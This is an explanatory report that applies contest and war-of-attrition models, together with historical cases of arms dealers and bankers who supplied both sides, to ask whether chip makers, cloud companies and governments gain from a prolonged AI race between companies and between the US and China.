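# Who gains from an unfinished AI race: the incentives of chip suppliers, cloud companies and developers

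## What it means to gain from an unfinished race

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI systems first. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in one, and the United States and China are in another. Several parties earn money or influence for as long as nobody has won, though most discussion of these races is about who will win and how safely. Chip makers sell to the competitors, cloud companies rent them computing power, and governments bargain over who may buy what. A party that would earn less after the race has a reason to want it to last longer. It may never act on that reason, and it may also prolong the race without meaning to.

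Lawsuits are an everyday example. In an American class action, a lawyer represents a large group of people who each have little at stake and who rarely check the bill. Some courts set the lawyer's fee by the hour, while others award a percentage of the settlement. A lawyer paid a percentage gets nothing until the case ends, but one paid by the hour keeps earning while talks go on and would earn less by accepting a fair early offer. Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, studied 408 class actions that four federal district courts closed between 1992 and 1994. Settlements came early where courts tended to award percentages, but where courts tended to use hourly fees, cases were less likely to settle early and more likely to settle near the trial date. Helland (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*,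 had already found in other data that hourly fees lengthen the time to settlement.

Economists call lawsuits, elections and patent races contests. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, uses the term for any situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly effort. A contest success function converts those efforts into each rival's chance of winning, or into its share of the prize if the rivals can divide it. In the simplest such function, a rival's chance equals its share of total spending, so a company that spends $3 billion against a rival's $1 billion has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is that chance times the value of the prize, minus its spending, which it does not get back whether it wins or loses.

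In this basic model, the rivals are the only parties and the length of the contest doesn't matter. Analyzing who gains from delay requires adding time and third parties, such as suppliers, sponsors, buyers, mediators and others who can affect the contest but do not compete for the prize. A party's flow payoff is what it earns per year while the race goes on. Its end payoff is what its position is worth once the race is over, which depends on how the race ends. Prolonging means delaying the end. Balancing means helping the weaker rival or holding back the stronger, so that neither pulls away. Stalling is delay by a contestant or negotiator who gains more from the present state than from a settlement, such as a lawyer paid by the hour who delays answering a fair offer. In a war of attrition, each side pays to stay in and the last to give up takes the prize, so an outsider who covers one side's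 costs can lengthen the fight.

### Two races, one supply chain

In the race among companies, frontier developers, which train the most capable models, compete for commercial leadership. Sources disagree about how much the winner would gain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development to a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities collects disproportionate rewards. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), thinks this outcome is far from certain. He argues that people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas a ChatGPT user loses nothing if a colleague prefers Claude, and switching between the two is fairly easy.

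The United States and China are competing for military and economic power. Furman's doubts carry less weight here because he grants that the second-best system may not work at all in cybersecurity and espionage. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Others doubt that there is a single race to win. In GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, Heather West of Eurasia Group says the United States leads in the most capable models, while China leads in getting its cheaper models used around the world, though these are four to eight months behind the American frontier. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) ask how real the race is. Furman sees constant racing with no finish line. If he is right, the suppliers' income will continue without anyone having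 to prolong the race, until money, politics or an accident stops that income.

Both races draw on the same few suppliers. Hindustan Times' *The chip war behind Nvidia's Jenson Huang scandal* describes how ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips, and Nvidia designs the chips that developers use most. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chip makers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. This report refers to chip sellers and cloud companies together as compute suppliers.

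Some suppliers also compete in the race. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains its own frontier models, so Anthropic, which leases Google's chips, pays a rival for part of its computing power. A supplier in that position may be tempted to refuse or degrade an input that its customers need to compete with it, a practice called foreclosure. Governments also have two roles. They compete in the race between states, and they are third parties in the race among companies, where they license exports and buy chips for national projects. Mint's *What the era of ‘sovereign AI’ means for chip makers* reported in 2025 that a Bank of America analyst put that market at $50 billion a year in the long term.

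### When a later end pays

Suppose a party earns f a year while the race goes on. The race ends with a yearly probability rate h, so that it lasts 1/h years on average, and at that moment the party's position becomes worth W. The party discounts future money at the rate r. Call the value of its position today V. Over a short stretch of time the position has to yield the normal return rV, and that yield comes from the flow f plus the chance h that the race ends and W replaces V:

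rV = f + h(W − V), which gives V = (f + hW)/(r + h).

V is a weighted average of f/r, the value of the position if the race never ended, and W, the end payoff. A lower h moves weight from W to f/r, so the party prefers a later end exactly when f/r is larger than W. This is the same as f being larger than rW, which is what the party could earn each year if it already had the end payoff and invested it.

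If f = 10 and r = 0.1, then f/r = 100. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| End payoff W | V if h = 0.5 (two years on average) | V if h = 0.2 (five years on average) | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66.7 | 73.3 | Yes |
| 150 | 141.7 | 133.3 | No |

Both parties in the table earn 10 a year from the race, but only one wants it to last. One therefore cannot tell from a party's high earnings during a race whether it wants the race to last without also knowing what it would have afterwards. The rate h affects only how much is at stake and does not appear in the condition. For the party with W = 60, moving the expected end from two years to five is worth 6.7, or about eight months of its earnings from the race. If the expense or legal risk of prolonging the race outweighs that gain, the party will not try to prolong it.

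Patience makes delay more attractive. At r = 0.05 the threshold f/r rises to 200, so even the party with W = 150 prefers a later end. Growth does too. If f and W both grow by 5 per cent a year, the condition for preferring delay becomes f > (r − 0.05)W. The flow f must be net of costs, so it is negative for a developer that loses money every year it stays in the race. It is also negative for the lawyer paid a percentage, who bears the cost of negotiating and collects only at the end.

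Economists who model racing developers often leave out the flow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to put into research. Gan leaves what they earn from customers during the race out of their payoffs to isolate the incentive to go faster. This amounts to setting f at zero, so a laboratory in the model may accept delay because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, but never because the laboratory earns money while the race continues.

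### How a race can end

So far W has been a single number, but a race can end in several ways, and they pay very differently.

One contestant may pull so far ahead that the others give up. The winner then gets a much larger end payoff than its rivals, and a supplier that had several customers bidding against each other is left with one. A race can also end in a negotiated stop, which lets the contestants keep what they have and save what they would have spent on racing, often leaving suppliers worse off. When the naval powers met in Geneva in 1927, the three big American shipyards had just received $53.7 million in cruiser orders, and a successful conference would have cut these orders substantially, according to the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), the product of a Senate inquiry into the arms trade.

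A financial collapse ends a race because the money runs out. Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, an investor's essay from an earlier phase of the boom, argued that if the big technology companies stopped buying, demand would fall steeply along the whole chain. Suppliers' exposure has since grown more direct. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* lists weaker chip prices, slower orders and losses on Nvidia's guarantees among the risks to the company of financing more capacity than the market can absorb. Finally, a race can end in disaster, and in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the end payoff for all of them.

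With several endings, h is the sum of their separate rates and W is their average payoff, weighted by those rates. The party gains from making a particular ending likelier exactly when that ending pays more than V, the present value of its position. Here is the party with W = 60 again, now imagined as a developer with invented odds:

| Ending | Yearly rate | End payoff | Does the party gain if it becomes likelier? |
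|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | 0.20 | 50 | No |
| Negotiated stop | 0.20 | 95 | Yes |
| Financial collapse | 0.05 | 20 | No |
| Disaster | 0.05 | 0 | No |

The rates add up to 0.5, the average payoff is 60 and V is 66.7, as before. This developer would like the race to last, since 60 is less than 100. It would still sign a stop, because a payoff of 95 is less than the 100 from a race that never ends but more than the 66.7 it expects from a race that may end badly. Doubling the rate of a stop raises V to 73.8, and doubling the rate of a single winner lowers it to 62.5.

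Lawyers have similar incentives. In Helland and Klick's account, a lawyer paid by the hour delays settling for as long as possible. Just before the trial, though, the lawyer will accept almost any offer the judge is likely to approve, because losing in court means going unpaid.

### Long, fast, close, or open to every buyer

People who suspect a supplier of wanting the race to continue often confuse four different wishes. Two of these are for a long race, which ends late, and for a fast one, in which rivals push hard and therefore buy more each year. If the finish line is fixed, the two conflict, because a faster race ends sooner. In Gan's scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. A deliberate limit of this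 kind, usually a joint one, is called pacing, and in his model it makes the race slower, longer and safer. If there is no finish line, as Furman thinks, a race can be both fast and long, which is presumably what a chip seller would like best.

A close race is different from a prolonged one. Evenly matched rivals may each spend heavily for years, or may push each other to finish sooner. Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder. Balancing therefore does not necessarily prolong a race, and anyone who claims that it does in a given case has to show it.

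A chip supplier can sell to every side even if the race isn't close. When the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, it planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art, Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race*. Under that plan, Nvidia would have customers in both countries while the United States kept its lead.

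### Incentive, conduct and intent

The condition f > rW describes a party's incentive. It doesn't establish the party's conduct (what it does) or its intent (what it means to achieve). BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* lists tests that researchers use to grade evidence when they reconstruct single cases. A "straw in the wind" gives an explanation some support without confirming it, a "hoop" is a test the explanation must pass to remain viable, and a "smoking gun" is evidence strong enough to confirm it. The incentive condition is a hoop test, because a company that fails it has no financial motive to prolong the race, but many companies will pass it without having done anything to prolong the race.

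The Nye Committee's investigation illustrates the difference between profiting from war and conspiring to cause it. Before the hearings, its chairman, Senator Gerald Nye, promised to prove that war was a matter of profit for the few. The U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death* reports that after 93 hearings and more than 200 witnesses, the committee had found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy among arms makers. This finding deserves some trust because Nye was eager to make the case against them.

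The Nye Committee did, however, find letters on the narrower matter of delay. In 1924 a Belgian licensee of the gun maker Colt wrote that the industry's interest was to prevent a new agreement on the arms trade, and proposed stalling it by "lengthening the controversies" and wearing out the bodies working on it. A vice president of Electric Boat, which supplied submarines to Peru, complained that the State Department's diplomacy had slowed Peruvian orders. His letter proves that he knew diplomacy was bad for his business, but not that he did anything to obstruct it. The shipbuilders' agent at Geneva claimed credit for the failure of the 1927 conference. His claim is good evidence that he tried to make it fail, but weaker evidence that he succeeded, since lobbyists have reasons to boast.

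Helland and Klick compared lawyers under different fee rules and found that the timing of settlements varied with how the lawyers were paid. This is evidence of how lawyers behaved across many cases, but without letters to draw on, the study couldn't show intent in any particular case. The four districts it covered were also not a random sample.

Clear evidence that a company meant to prolong the AI race would be a memo or testimony stating that aim. Without it, one could look for conduct that is hard to explain otherwise, such as a supplier with no commercial reason to spread its sales turning away a higher-paying leader to keep a laggard in business. Selling to every bidder at the market price is as consistent with ordinary trade as with a plan to prolong the race. No document setting out such a plan by a chip maker, cloud company or developer appears to have become public.

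## The arms dealer who sells to both sides

An arms dealer is a simple example of a third party that earns money from a contest, because it takes no part in the fight and has no claim on the land its customers are fighting over. *War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014) asks whether a dealer who cares only about profit would arm one side or both. Arming both isn't obviously more profitable, because a buyer might pay extra to be the only one with weapons.

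In Vesperoni's model, two buyers compete for resources worth 1, and both depend on the same dealer for arms. The dealer makes each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a quantity at a price, and each decides independently whether to accept. A contest success function then divides the resources. It treats the buyers alike, and more arms raise a buyer's own share and lower its rival's. Each buyer's payoff is its share minus what it paid, and the dealer's is the payments minus a cost c per unit delivered. Since the dealer knows what the arms are worth to each buyer, it charges exactly that much, and an indifferent buyer accepts.

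Vesperoni calls a contest success function exhaustive if the buyers' shares always add up to the whole, so one buyer gains only what the other loses. His main result, Theorem 4.1, is that under any exhaustive function the dealer arms both sides if arms cost less than a critical amount, and neither side if they cost more. Arming both sides also lowers total welfare, which he defines as the sum of the three parties' payoffs.

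### Two units for each buyer

Suppose that a buyer with y₁ units of new arms, facing a rival with y₂, gets the share

(1 + y₁)/(2 + y₁ + y₂).

This is the proportional rule from the introduction, with each side owning one unit before the dealer arrives. If neither buys, they split the resources evenly. If one side buys 2 units and its rival buys none, the buyer gets 3/4, so the arms are worth 0.25 to it. If both buy 2 units, each gets 3/6, or half. If only one refused, its share would fall to 1/4, so each again pays 0.25. The table adds a production cost of 1/16 per unit.

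| Who buys 2 units | Shares | Payments to the dealer | What the buyers keep | Dealer's profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 each | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When both sides buy arms, they divide the resources as they would have without any, but each keeps 0.25 instead of 0.5. Of the 0.5 they lose between them, 0.25 is the dealer's profit. The other 0.25 is spent making four units of arms that cancel each other out, and total welfare falls by that amount.

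If the dealer lowers its price slightly, to 0.24, each buyer does better by accepting, whatever the other does. A buyer whose rival accepts gets 0.26 by accepting and 0.25 by refusing, and one whose rival refuses gets 0.51 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing. Both therefore buy and get 0.26 each, although each would get 0.5 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, the dealer stops selling when a unit costs more than 0.25 to make, since no buyer would pay that much per unit even for a very small quantity. When a unit costs 1/16 to make, the dealer profits most by selling 2 units to each buyer, as the table shows.

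### Does a buyer pay more when its rival is armed?

Vesperoni explains the theorem by saying that a buyer will pay more for weapons when its opponent has them, so that the dealer earns most by playing the buyers off against each other. In the example, however, a buyer pays 0.25 whether its rival has arms or not. His proof shows why. Write s(a, b) for the share of a buyer with a units whose rival has b. A lone customer for q units pays s(q, 0) − ½. If the dealer delivers q₁ to one buyer and q₂ to the other, their payments add up to

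[s(q₁, q₂) − s(0, q₂)] + [s(q₂, q₁) − s(0, q₁)].

Under an exhaustive function, s(q₁, q₂) and s(q₂, q₁) sum to 1. What a buyer gets by refusing, s(0, q₂), is whatever its armed rival leaves, or 1 − s(q₂, 0). The total is therefore

[s(q₁, 0) − ½] + [s(q₂, 0) − ½],

which is exactly what the dealer would have earned from two separate sales, each to a buyer whose rival had no arms. Any sale that is profitable with one buyer is therefore worth making to both, and if no single sale is profitable, a pair isn't either.

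When the deliveries are equal, arming the rival does not change what a buyer pays. A buyer who refuses gets 0.25 instead of 0.5, but a buyer who accepts also gets less, 0.5 instead of 0.75, so the difference, which is what the buyer pays, stays at 0.25. When the deliveries are unequal, one buyer pays more and the other pays less, but the total does not change. If one takes 2 units and the other 4, the first pays 0.208 instead of the 0.25 it would pay as the only customer, and the second pays 0.375 instead of 0.333. Both pairs of payments add up to 0.583.

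So the theorem stands, but for a different reason from the one Vesperoni gives in words. The dealer gains by arming the second buyer because that sale brings in money without reducing the total it can collect from the two. Rivalry leaves the buyers with less when both have arms, but it doesn't raise the price the dealer can charge for the same quantity.

### When the dealer prefers one customer

The theorem can fail when someone besides the two buyers has a claim to the resources. Vesperoni imagines an outsider with a fixed stock of arms who buys nothing from the dealer. The buyers' shares can then add up to less than 1, because the outsider keeps the rest.

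Suppose a buyer without arms gets nothing, and the slightest lead over the other buyer brings total victory. The dealer delivers the smallest possible quantity to one buyer, who takes everything and pays 1 for it. Arming both would bring in ½ from each, the same total at twice the cost. This result depends on the outsider. Without the outsider, each buyer would hold half even when neither was armed, so a lone customer would pay only ½ to gain the other half. The dealer would then have to sell to both buyers to collect 1, as the theorem predicts.

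Increasing returns to arms can also lead the dealer to favour one side. Here an unarmed buyer again gets nothing, so each customer is willing to pay its entire share, and the dealer's income equals everything its customers take from the outsider. Suppose a buyer's fighting strength is the square of its arms, the outsider's strength is 1, and resources are divided in proportion to strength. One buyer with four units takes 16/17 of the resources, or 0.94, while two buyers with two units each take a combined 8/9, or 0.89. With decreasing returns, the dealer earns more by selling to both. If strength is the square root of arms, one buyer with four units takes 0.67, while two buyers with two units each take a combined 0.74.

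Vesperoni counts the sales in both cases as efficient, even when the dealer arms both sides. But his measure of welfare covers only the dealer and the two buyers, so it doesn't fall even if the outsider loses everything.

His remaining exception concerns arms that shrink what the buyers have to share, because the two buyers weaken each other while a neutral outsider gains. Under the function he uses, each buyer gets a third of the resources when both are unarmed, but only a fifth when each has 2 units of arms. The dealer then earns more by selling to one buyer and keeping the other unarmed, because a second sale would reduce what the first customer is paying for.

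This exception is narrower than Vesperoni claims, because his proof counts only one buyer's payment when the dealer sells to two. With both payments counted, selling one unit to each buyer brings in 0.100, more than the 0.095 from selling two units to one buyer. Selling to one buyer brings in more only at larger quantities. Six units, for example, bring in 0.133 from one buyer and 0.111 when split evenly between two. The exception therefore applies only when arms are so cheap that the dealer wants to sell in bulk.

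The theorem would apply to two AI developers dividing a market of fixed size. If computing power lets them take business from other industries, those industries correspond to the outsider. The supplier's choice between selling to one developer or both then depends partly on whether doubling a developer's computing power more than doubles its competitive strength.

### Payment for not selling

Vesperoni's dealer earns money only by delivering arms, but *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) showed that a seller can sometimes earn more by delivering nothing. The paper begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these missiles but feared that they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and both powers paid. In 1994 the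 United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and President Clinton gave a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

In a model by Jehiel and colleagues, a seller has one item that several buyers could use, and each buyer is harmed if another gets it. The seller announces that if a buyer refuses to take part, the item will go to the rival whose ownership would harm that buyer most. Each buyer will therefore pay up to the value of that harm, called its "worst fear", to keep that rival from getting the item.

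Suppose two buyers each value an item at 10, and each would suffer a harm of 15 if the other got it. The seller can charge one of them 25, which is 10 for the item's value and 15 for the harm avoided. The other buyer pays nothing, because it suffers the harm anyway. If the seller keeps the item, each buyer pays 15 to keep the other from getting it, and the seller collects 30. The seller does better by keeping the item whenever each possible owner would do more harm to the others than the item is worth to that owner.

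If the buyers agreed to refuse, neither would pay or suffer harm, but either could then get the item for slightly less than 10. The agreement would therefore collapse unless they could pay each other to honor it. Not selling can still be profitable when buyers have private information about how much they value the item and how much harm they would do with it, although the seller then sometimes sells when everyone would be better off if it didn't, or keeps an item it should have sold.

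The strategy works only if the seller can make credible commitments. Buyers must believe that it would carry out its threat, and that it won't take their money and sell the item later. Ukraine could reassure those paying it on the second point by dismantling the missiles, since it could then no longer sell them. A seller that only promises not to sell keeps the goods and can threaten again. Jehiel and colleagues mention China's promise not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, which it made in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports.

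The same threat would be profitable in the earlier example. Suppose the dealer tells each buyer that it will give the rival 2 units unless the buyer pays. Each buyer would keep half the resources if both paid but only a quarter if it alone refused, so each would pay up to 0.25. The dealer would still collect 0.5 but spend nothing on production, so its profit would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. No resources would be wasted, and total welfare would stay at 1. The buyers would still have 0.25 each.

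### A dealer who is also a contestant

So far the dealer has had no stake in who wins. Vesperoni suggests extending the model to contestants who sell arms to each other, and *Trading Arms With the Enemy* (Malizard and Pietri, 2017) models such contestants. Two rivals divide their wealth between weapons and ordinary production. One may then sell some of its weapons to the other at an agreed price before they contend for the prize.

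Suppose delivering the weapons would shift 10 units' worth of the prize from the seller to the buyer, and a unit of wealth produces 1.25 units in the seller's economy and 1 in the buyer's. The buyer will pay up to 10. The seller needs only 8 to make up its loss of 10, because it can invest the payment in ordinary production. Any price between 8 and 10 therefore leaves both better off. If the seller were the less productive of the two, no such price would exist and one side would break the agreement. The seller's weapons must also be better than those the buyer can make for itself.

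Malizard and Pietri give the example of Britain before 1914, which bought steel, optical equipment and dye for khaki uniforms from Germany even though it regarded Germany as a threat. Their result is relevant to AI companies that supply their own competitors. Such a sale may be profitable even though it strengthens a rival, and an observer can infer little from it about whether the seller wants the contest to continue.

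### Submarines and war loans

Vesperoni lists historical cases from the late Middle Ages onwards in which opposing sides bought weapons, credit or oil from the same supplier. In one, the Swedish company Nordenfelt sold some of the first military submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. Aytan (2023) confirms the sales in a history of Ottoman submarines, *Osmanlı’nın Son Devrinde Türk Denizaltıcılığı (1886-1923)*. In June 1885, Thorsten Nordenfelt invited the Ottoman navy minister to send an officer to watch trials near Copenhagen. Greece bought the trial boat that year for £9,000. In January 1886 the Ottomans signed a contract for two larger boats at £11,000 each, and the company later opened talks with Russia, another Ottoman rival.

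The company clearly courted both sides, but the evidence that it profited from their fear of each other is weaker. Aytan accepts that the Greek purchase influenced the Ottomans but thinks they had more important reasons to buy, such as defending the straits at Istanbul and Çanakkale. The boats were unstable under water and did little for either navy. Greece never used its boat in operations, and the Ottomans kept theirs on a slipway until retiring them in 1910.

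Vesperoni attributes the sales to the Greek arms broker Basil Zaharoff. The Naval Submarine League traces his part in the Greek purchase to a single source, so it is less certain than the purchase itself. *Dünya Silah Sanayisini Şekillendiren Bir Osmanlı Rumu*, a Turkish study of his life, describes how he later supported Greece with money and arms, including in its attempt to capture İzmir. If he brokered both deals, he sold to the enemies of a country he favoured.

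The London bank Barings helped finance both sides of the Napoleonic Wars. Vesperoni writes that it handled almost all of Britain's new debt while arranging the money that France received for Louisiana. The Baring Archive's *The Louisiana Purchase* confirms the French transaction. The United States paid France partly in bonds with a face value of 60 million francs, which Barings and its Dutch partner, Hope & Co., bought from France for 52 million. The banks advanced Napoleon 10 million francs in July 1803, when Britain and France were again at war, and finished paying in April 1804.

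The Baring Archive quotes the British prime minister, Henry Addington, as saying that Britain would be wise to pay a million pounds to see Louisiana pass from France to America. But Andrew Roberts writes in *Napoleon: A Life*, excerpted in Isegoria's *Napoleon got his money, and Barings and Hopes made nearly $3 million* (2025), that Addington asked Barings to stop the payments to France. Barings agreed, but Hope & Co. kept paying with Barings' support. Roberts puts the banks' profit at nearly $3 million. The archive gives a less certain estimate, that they kept much of a discount worth $1.5 million.

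*Baring & Hope Anticipate Financing the Louisiana Purchase* (Neal, 2024) describes a letter of January 1803 in which Pierre Labouchère of Hope & Co. proposed to Alexander Baring that their two houses deal separately with France and the United States and bribe key people in both governments. The letter is good evidence that Labouchère meant to profit from both the buyer and the seller. It does not show that the bankers set out to finance both sides of a war, still less that they wanted the war to go on, since Britain and France were still at peace when he wrote.

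Vesperoni thinks such cases can help distinguish profit motives from political ones. He argues that a politically motivated seller will supply only its preferred side, so sales to both sides suggest that the seller is motivated by profit. But in one of his own examples, the United States sold comparable amounts of weapons to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel to maintain a balance of power, which is a political aim. Conversely, a dealer who cares only about profit will supply just one side when the theorem's exceptions apply. His cases also don't show how common sales to both sides are, since he chose them because they involved such sales. He notes that during the Cold War, states sold weapons almost exclusively to their allies.

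### Sales without a calendar

In Vesperoni's model, the dealer makes its offers once, the buyers divide the resources once, and nobody can place another order later. The model therefore explains why a dealer sells to both sides, but not why it would prolong their conflict. It has neither a flow payoff nor an end payoff, so it can't be used to check whether f is larger than rW.

The example does show that the dealer would lose from an agreement between its customers. If the two buyers could bind themselves not to buy, each would keep 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the dealer would lose its profit of 0.25. The Colt licensee who wanted to stall the arms talks of 1924 had this kind of interest. An agreement not to buy arms wouldn't end the conflict, though, because the buyers would still be rivals for the same resources.

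For the dealer to earn a recurring profit, the model would have to include arms that wear out or become obsolete, so that the buyers came back every year. Even then, a dealer who could sell the same goods to civilians might not mind peace. We would also need to know how arms affect the length of a conflict. Equal deliveries to both sides don't change how the resources are divided, which could mean a long stalemate or an early settlement. Vesperoni suggests that the arms trade might help rivals make peace, because they can judge each other's strength from purchases that both can see.

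## Outside powers and mediators in a war of attrition

A war of attrition model includes time, which Vesperoni's model of the arms dealer leaves out. McAfee (2000), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, compares the standard version to a game in which players hold up a hand to show they are still in. A player who lowers their hand can't raise it again, and the last player left takes the prize.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth v to each, and staying in costs each side c a year. If the rival gives up at a yearly rate λ, waiting brings in λv a year on average. A side that expects λv to exceed c will never quit, and one that expects it to fall short will quit at once. The fight can drag on only if the two are equal, so each side must give up at the rate

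λ = c/v.

Each side quits at random, at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between staying and leaving. The fight ends when either side quits. If the prize is worth v and fighting costs each side c per year, the fight ends at the rate 2c/v and lasts v/(2c) years on average. With v = 100 and c = 10, that is five years. Each side expects to spend 50 and has an even chance of winning 100, so on average it gains nothing. The two sides' combined spending is, on average, equal to the value of the prize.

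### A sponsor who pays for both sides

If a sponsor pays half of each side's costs, each side bears only 5 a year and gives up at a rate of 0.05 a year, so the fight lasts ten years on average instead of five. The contestants are no better off, since each still expects to spend 50 in total. The sponsor can expect to spend 100, which only prolongs the fight.

Whether this is worth the sponsor's money depends on what it earns from the fight. Say that it earns b a year before paying the subsidy, that its position is worth W once the fight is over, and that it discounts future money at 10 per cent. By the formula in the introduction, its position is worth (b + 0.2W)/0.3 if it pays nothing and (b − 10 + 0.1W)/0.2 if it pays the subsidy. The subsidy is profitable when

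b > 0.1W + 30.

The sponsor would like a longer fight once b exceeds 0.1W, but paying for one makes sense only if b exceeds 0.1W + 30, where 30 is three times the yearly subsidy. Between these two thresholds, the sponsor would like the fight to last longer but would lose money by paying to prolong it. This range is narrower for a supplier whose customers spend the subsidy on its products, as a laboratory may when a chip maker finances it.

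### Helping only one side

One might expect a side to hold out longer than its rival if a sponsor pays half its costs. In the standard model the opposite happens:

| Who gets half its costs paid | Rate at which A gives up | Rate at which B gives up | Average length | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 years | 50% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 years | 50% |
| Only A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.7 years | 33% |

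Each side's rate of quitting depends on how much its rival loses by waiting. If A loses little by waiting, A will consider giving up only if B is less likely to quit. McAfee calls this result a defect of the theory. He traces it to the assumption that a side can only stay in or leave, so a side that loses little by waiting can't use that advantage to overwhelm its rival. Real contestants can raise their effort. His example is American military thinking after Vietnam, which held that the public would not tolerate a long war and therefore called for overwhelming force at the start.

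The standard model also has other equilibria. If both sides believe that A will never quit, B should quit immediately. A sponsor might create this belief by publicly promising to cover A's costs for as long as necessary. The same money could therefore lengthen a fight or end it, depending on what the contestants think the sponsor will do. The formula v/(2c) applies only when neither side can convince the other that it will hold out longer.

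### Stalling and standoffs

A contestant may stall without any hope of winning. If defeat is certain and will cost it 100, delaying it by a year reduces the cost to about 91 in today's money at a discount rate of 10 per cent, so the contestant would pay up to 9 for the delay. A contestant may also stall because the fight is profitable. If it earns more each year than it spends, it has no reason ever to give up. A rival who knew this would quit, so this kind of stalling works best when the rival isn't sure or is making money too.

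Some contestants keep fighting because they have no other use for their resources. McAfee, writing during the browser war of the late 1990s, describes Netscape as fighting to survive against Microsoft. Netscape had far less money than Microsoft, but it also had less to gain by leaving, because Microsoft had other profitable uses for its money.

McAfee's own model resembles a tug of war. Two sides fight over a line of positions, and in each round the one that spends more pushes the front one step towards the other's end. Each side values winning most, then an unresolved contest, then losing. Both spend more as either gets close to victory. Positions in the middle of the line can have negative value for both sides, because each faces many more rounds of heavy spending, but neither will accept defeat.

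The two sides may then stop spending altogether. This standoff can be an equilibrium if a step forward would restart fighting that neither side expects to profit from. It may last forever. A supplier would earn nothing from it, but an outside power that draws influence from an unsettled dispute could benefit.

### When an outsider takes sides

So far the outsider has cared only about money. Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) adds a third party to a war of attrition in which each side has information the other lacks. The third party prefers one side to win and, if it joins the fight, wants to be on the winning side. It also receives a flow payoff while the fighting lasts, which is positive if the fighting is profitable for it and negative if costly.

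An example much simpler than Powell's model, with invented numbers, shows how these motives compete. The fight again lasts five years on average, and the sides are evenly matched. If the outsider stays neutral, a victory for A is worth 100 to it and a victory for B is worth 40. If it joins A, the fight ends immediately and A wins four times out of five, but the outsider gets nothing if B wins, so joining is worth 80. Staying neutral is worth (f + 14)/0.3, where f is what the outsider earns per year from the fighting and 14 is the yearly rate at which the fight ends, 0.2, times the average end payoff of 70.

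An outsider that earns nothing from the fighting should join A, because neutrality is worth only 47. If its yearly earnings from the fighting, f, are above 10, it does better by staying out. An outsider that earns 8 a year would prefer a longer fight, since 8 is more than a tenth of 70, but joining A is still its best choice, just as the developer in the introduction would still sign a stop.

Powell also finds a "boomerang" effect, which tends to make it hard to predict whom the third party will join and makes coalitions unstable. The standard war of attrition suggests one way expected help can hurt the side it favors. Suppose both sides expect the outsider to join A at a rate of 0.05 a year, after which B would surrender. Since A can win by waiting for the outsider, it will consider quitting only if B gives up at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.10. A still gives up at 0.10.

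Until the outsider acts, A is therefore twice as likely as B to quit, which gives an outsider that wants to be on the winning side reason to consider backing B instead. If it leans towards B, then B becomes the more likely to quit, for the same reason. The fight still lasts five years on average and A still wins half the time, so the prospect of help gains A nothing. This calculation relies on the random quitting that makes McAfee doubt the standard model.

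Chang, Potter and Sanders (2007), in *War and peace*, use a different model and reach a similarly open result. They find that the intervention that best serves a third party can either make peace or break it. In their model, the third party pursues its own interests, and peace may or may not be a by-product. As Potter and Scott (2010) point out in *Third-party intervention*, the model doesn't assume that the third party values peace or war for its own sake.

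### Why disputants ignore a neutral mediator

A mediator has no army and influences a dispute partly by telling each side what the other will do. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) asks when the sides should believe the mediator. In his model, one side holds most of what is in dispute and doesn't know how damaging the challenger would find a war. The holder makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

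In Kydd's illustrations, the challenger has 0.4 of the disputed prize and would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Its cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. If the holder concedes nothing, the chance of war is 50 per cent. Conceding 0.1 lowers it to 25 per cent, and conceding 0.2 lowers it to zero.

A mediator who only wants to prevent war will therefore always call the challenger determined, even when she thinks it would back down. The holder knows this and ignores her. If she favours the holder, it can believe her advice to make a concession because that advice goes against her own preference. But a mediator who is too partisan would advise against a concession that the holder itself would want to make.

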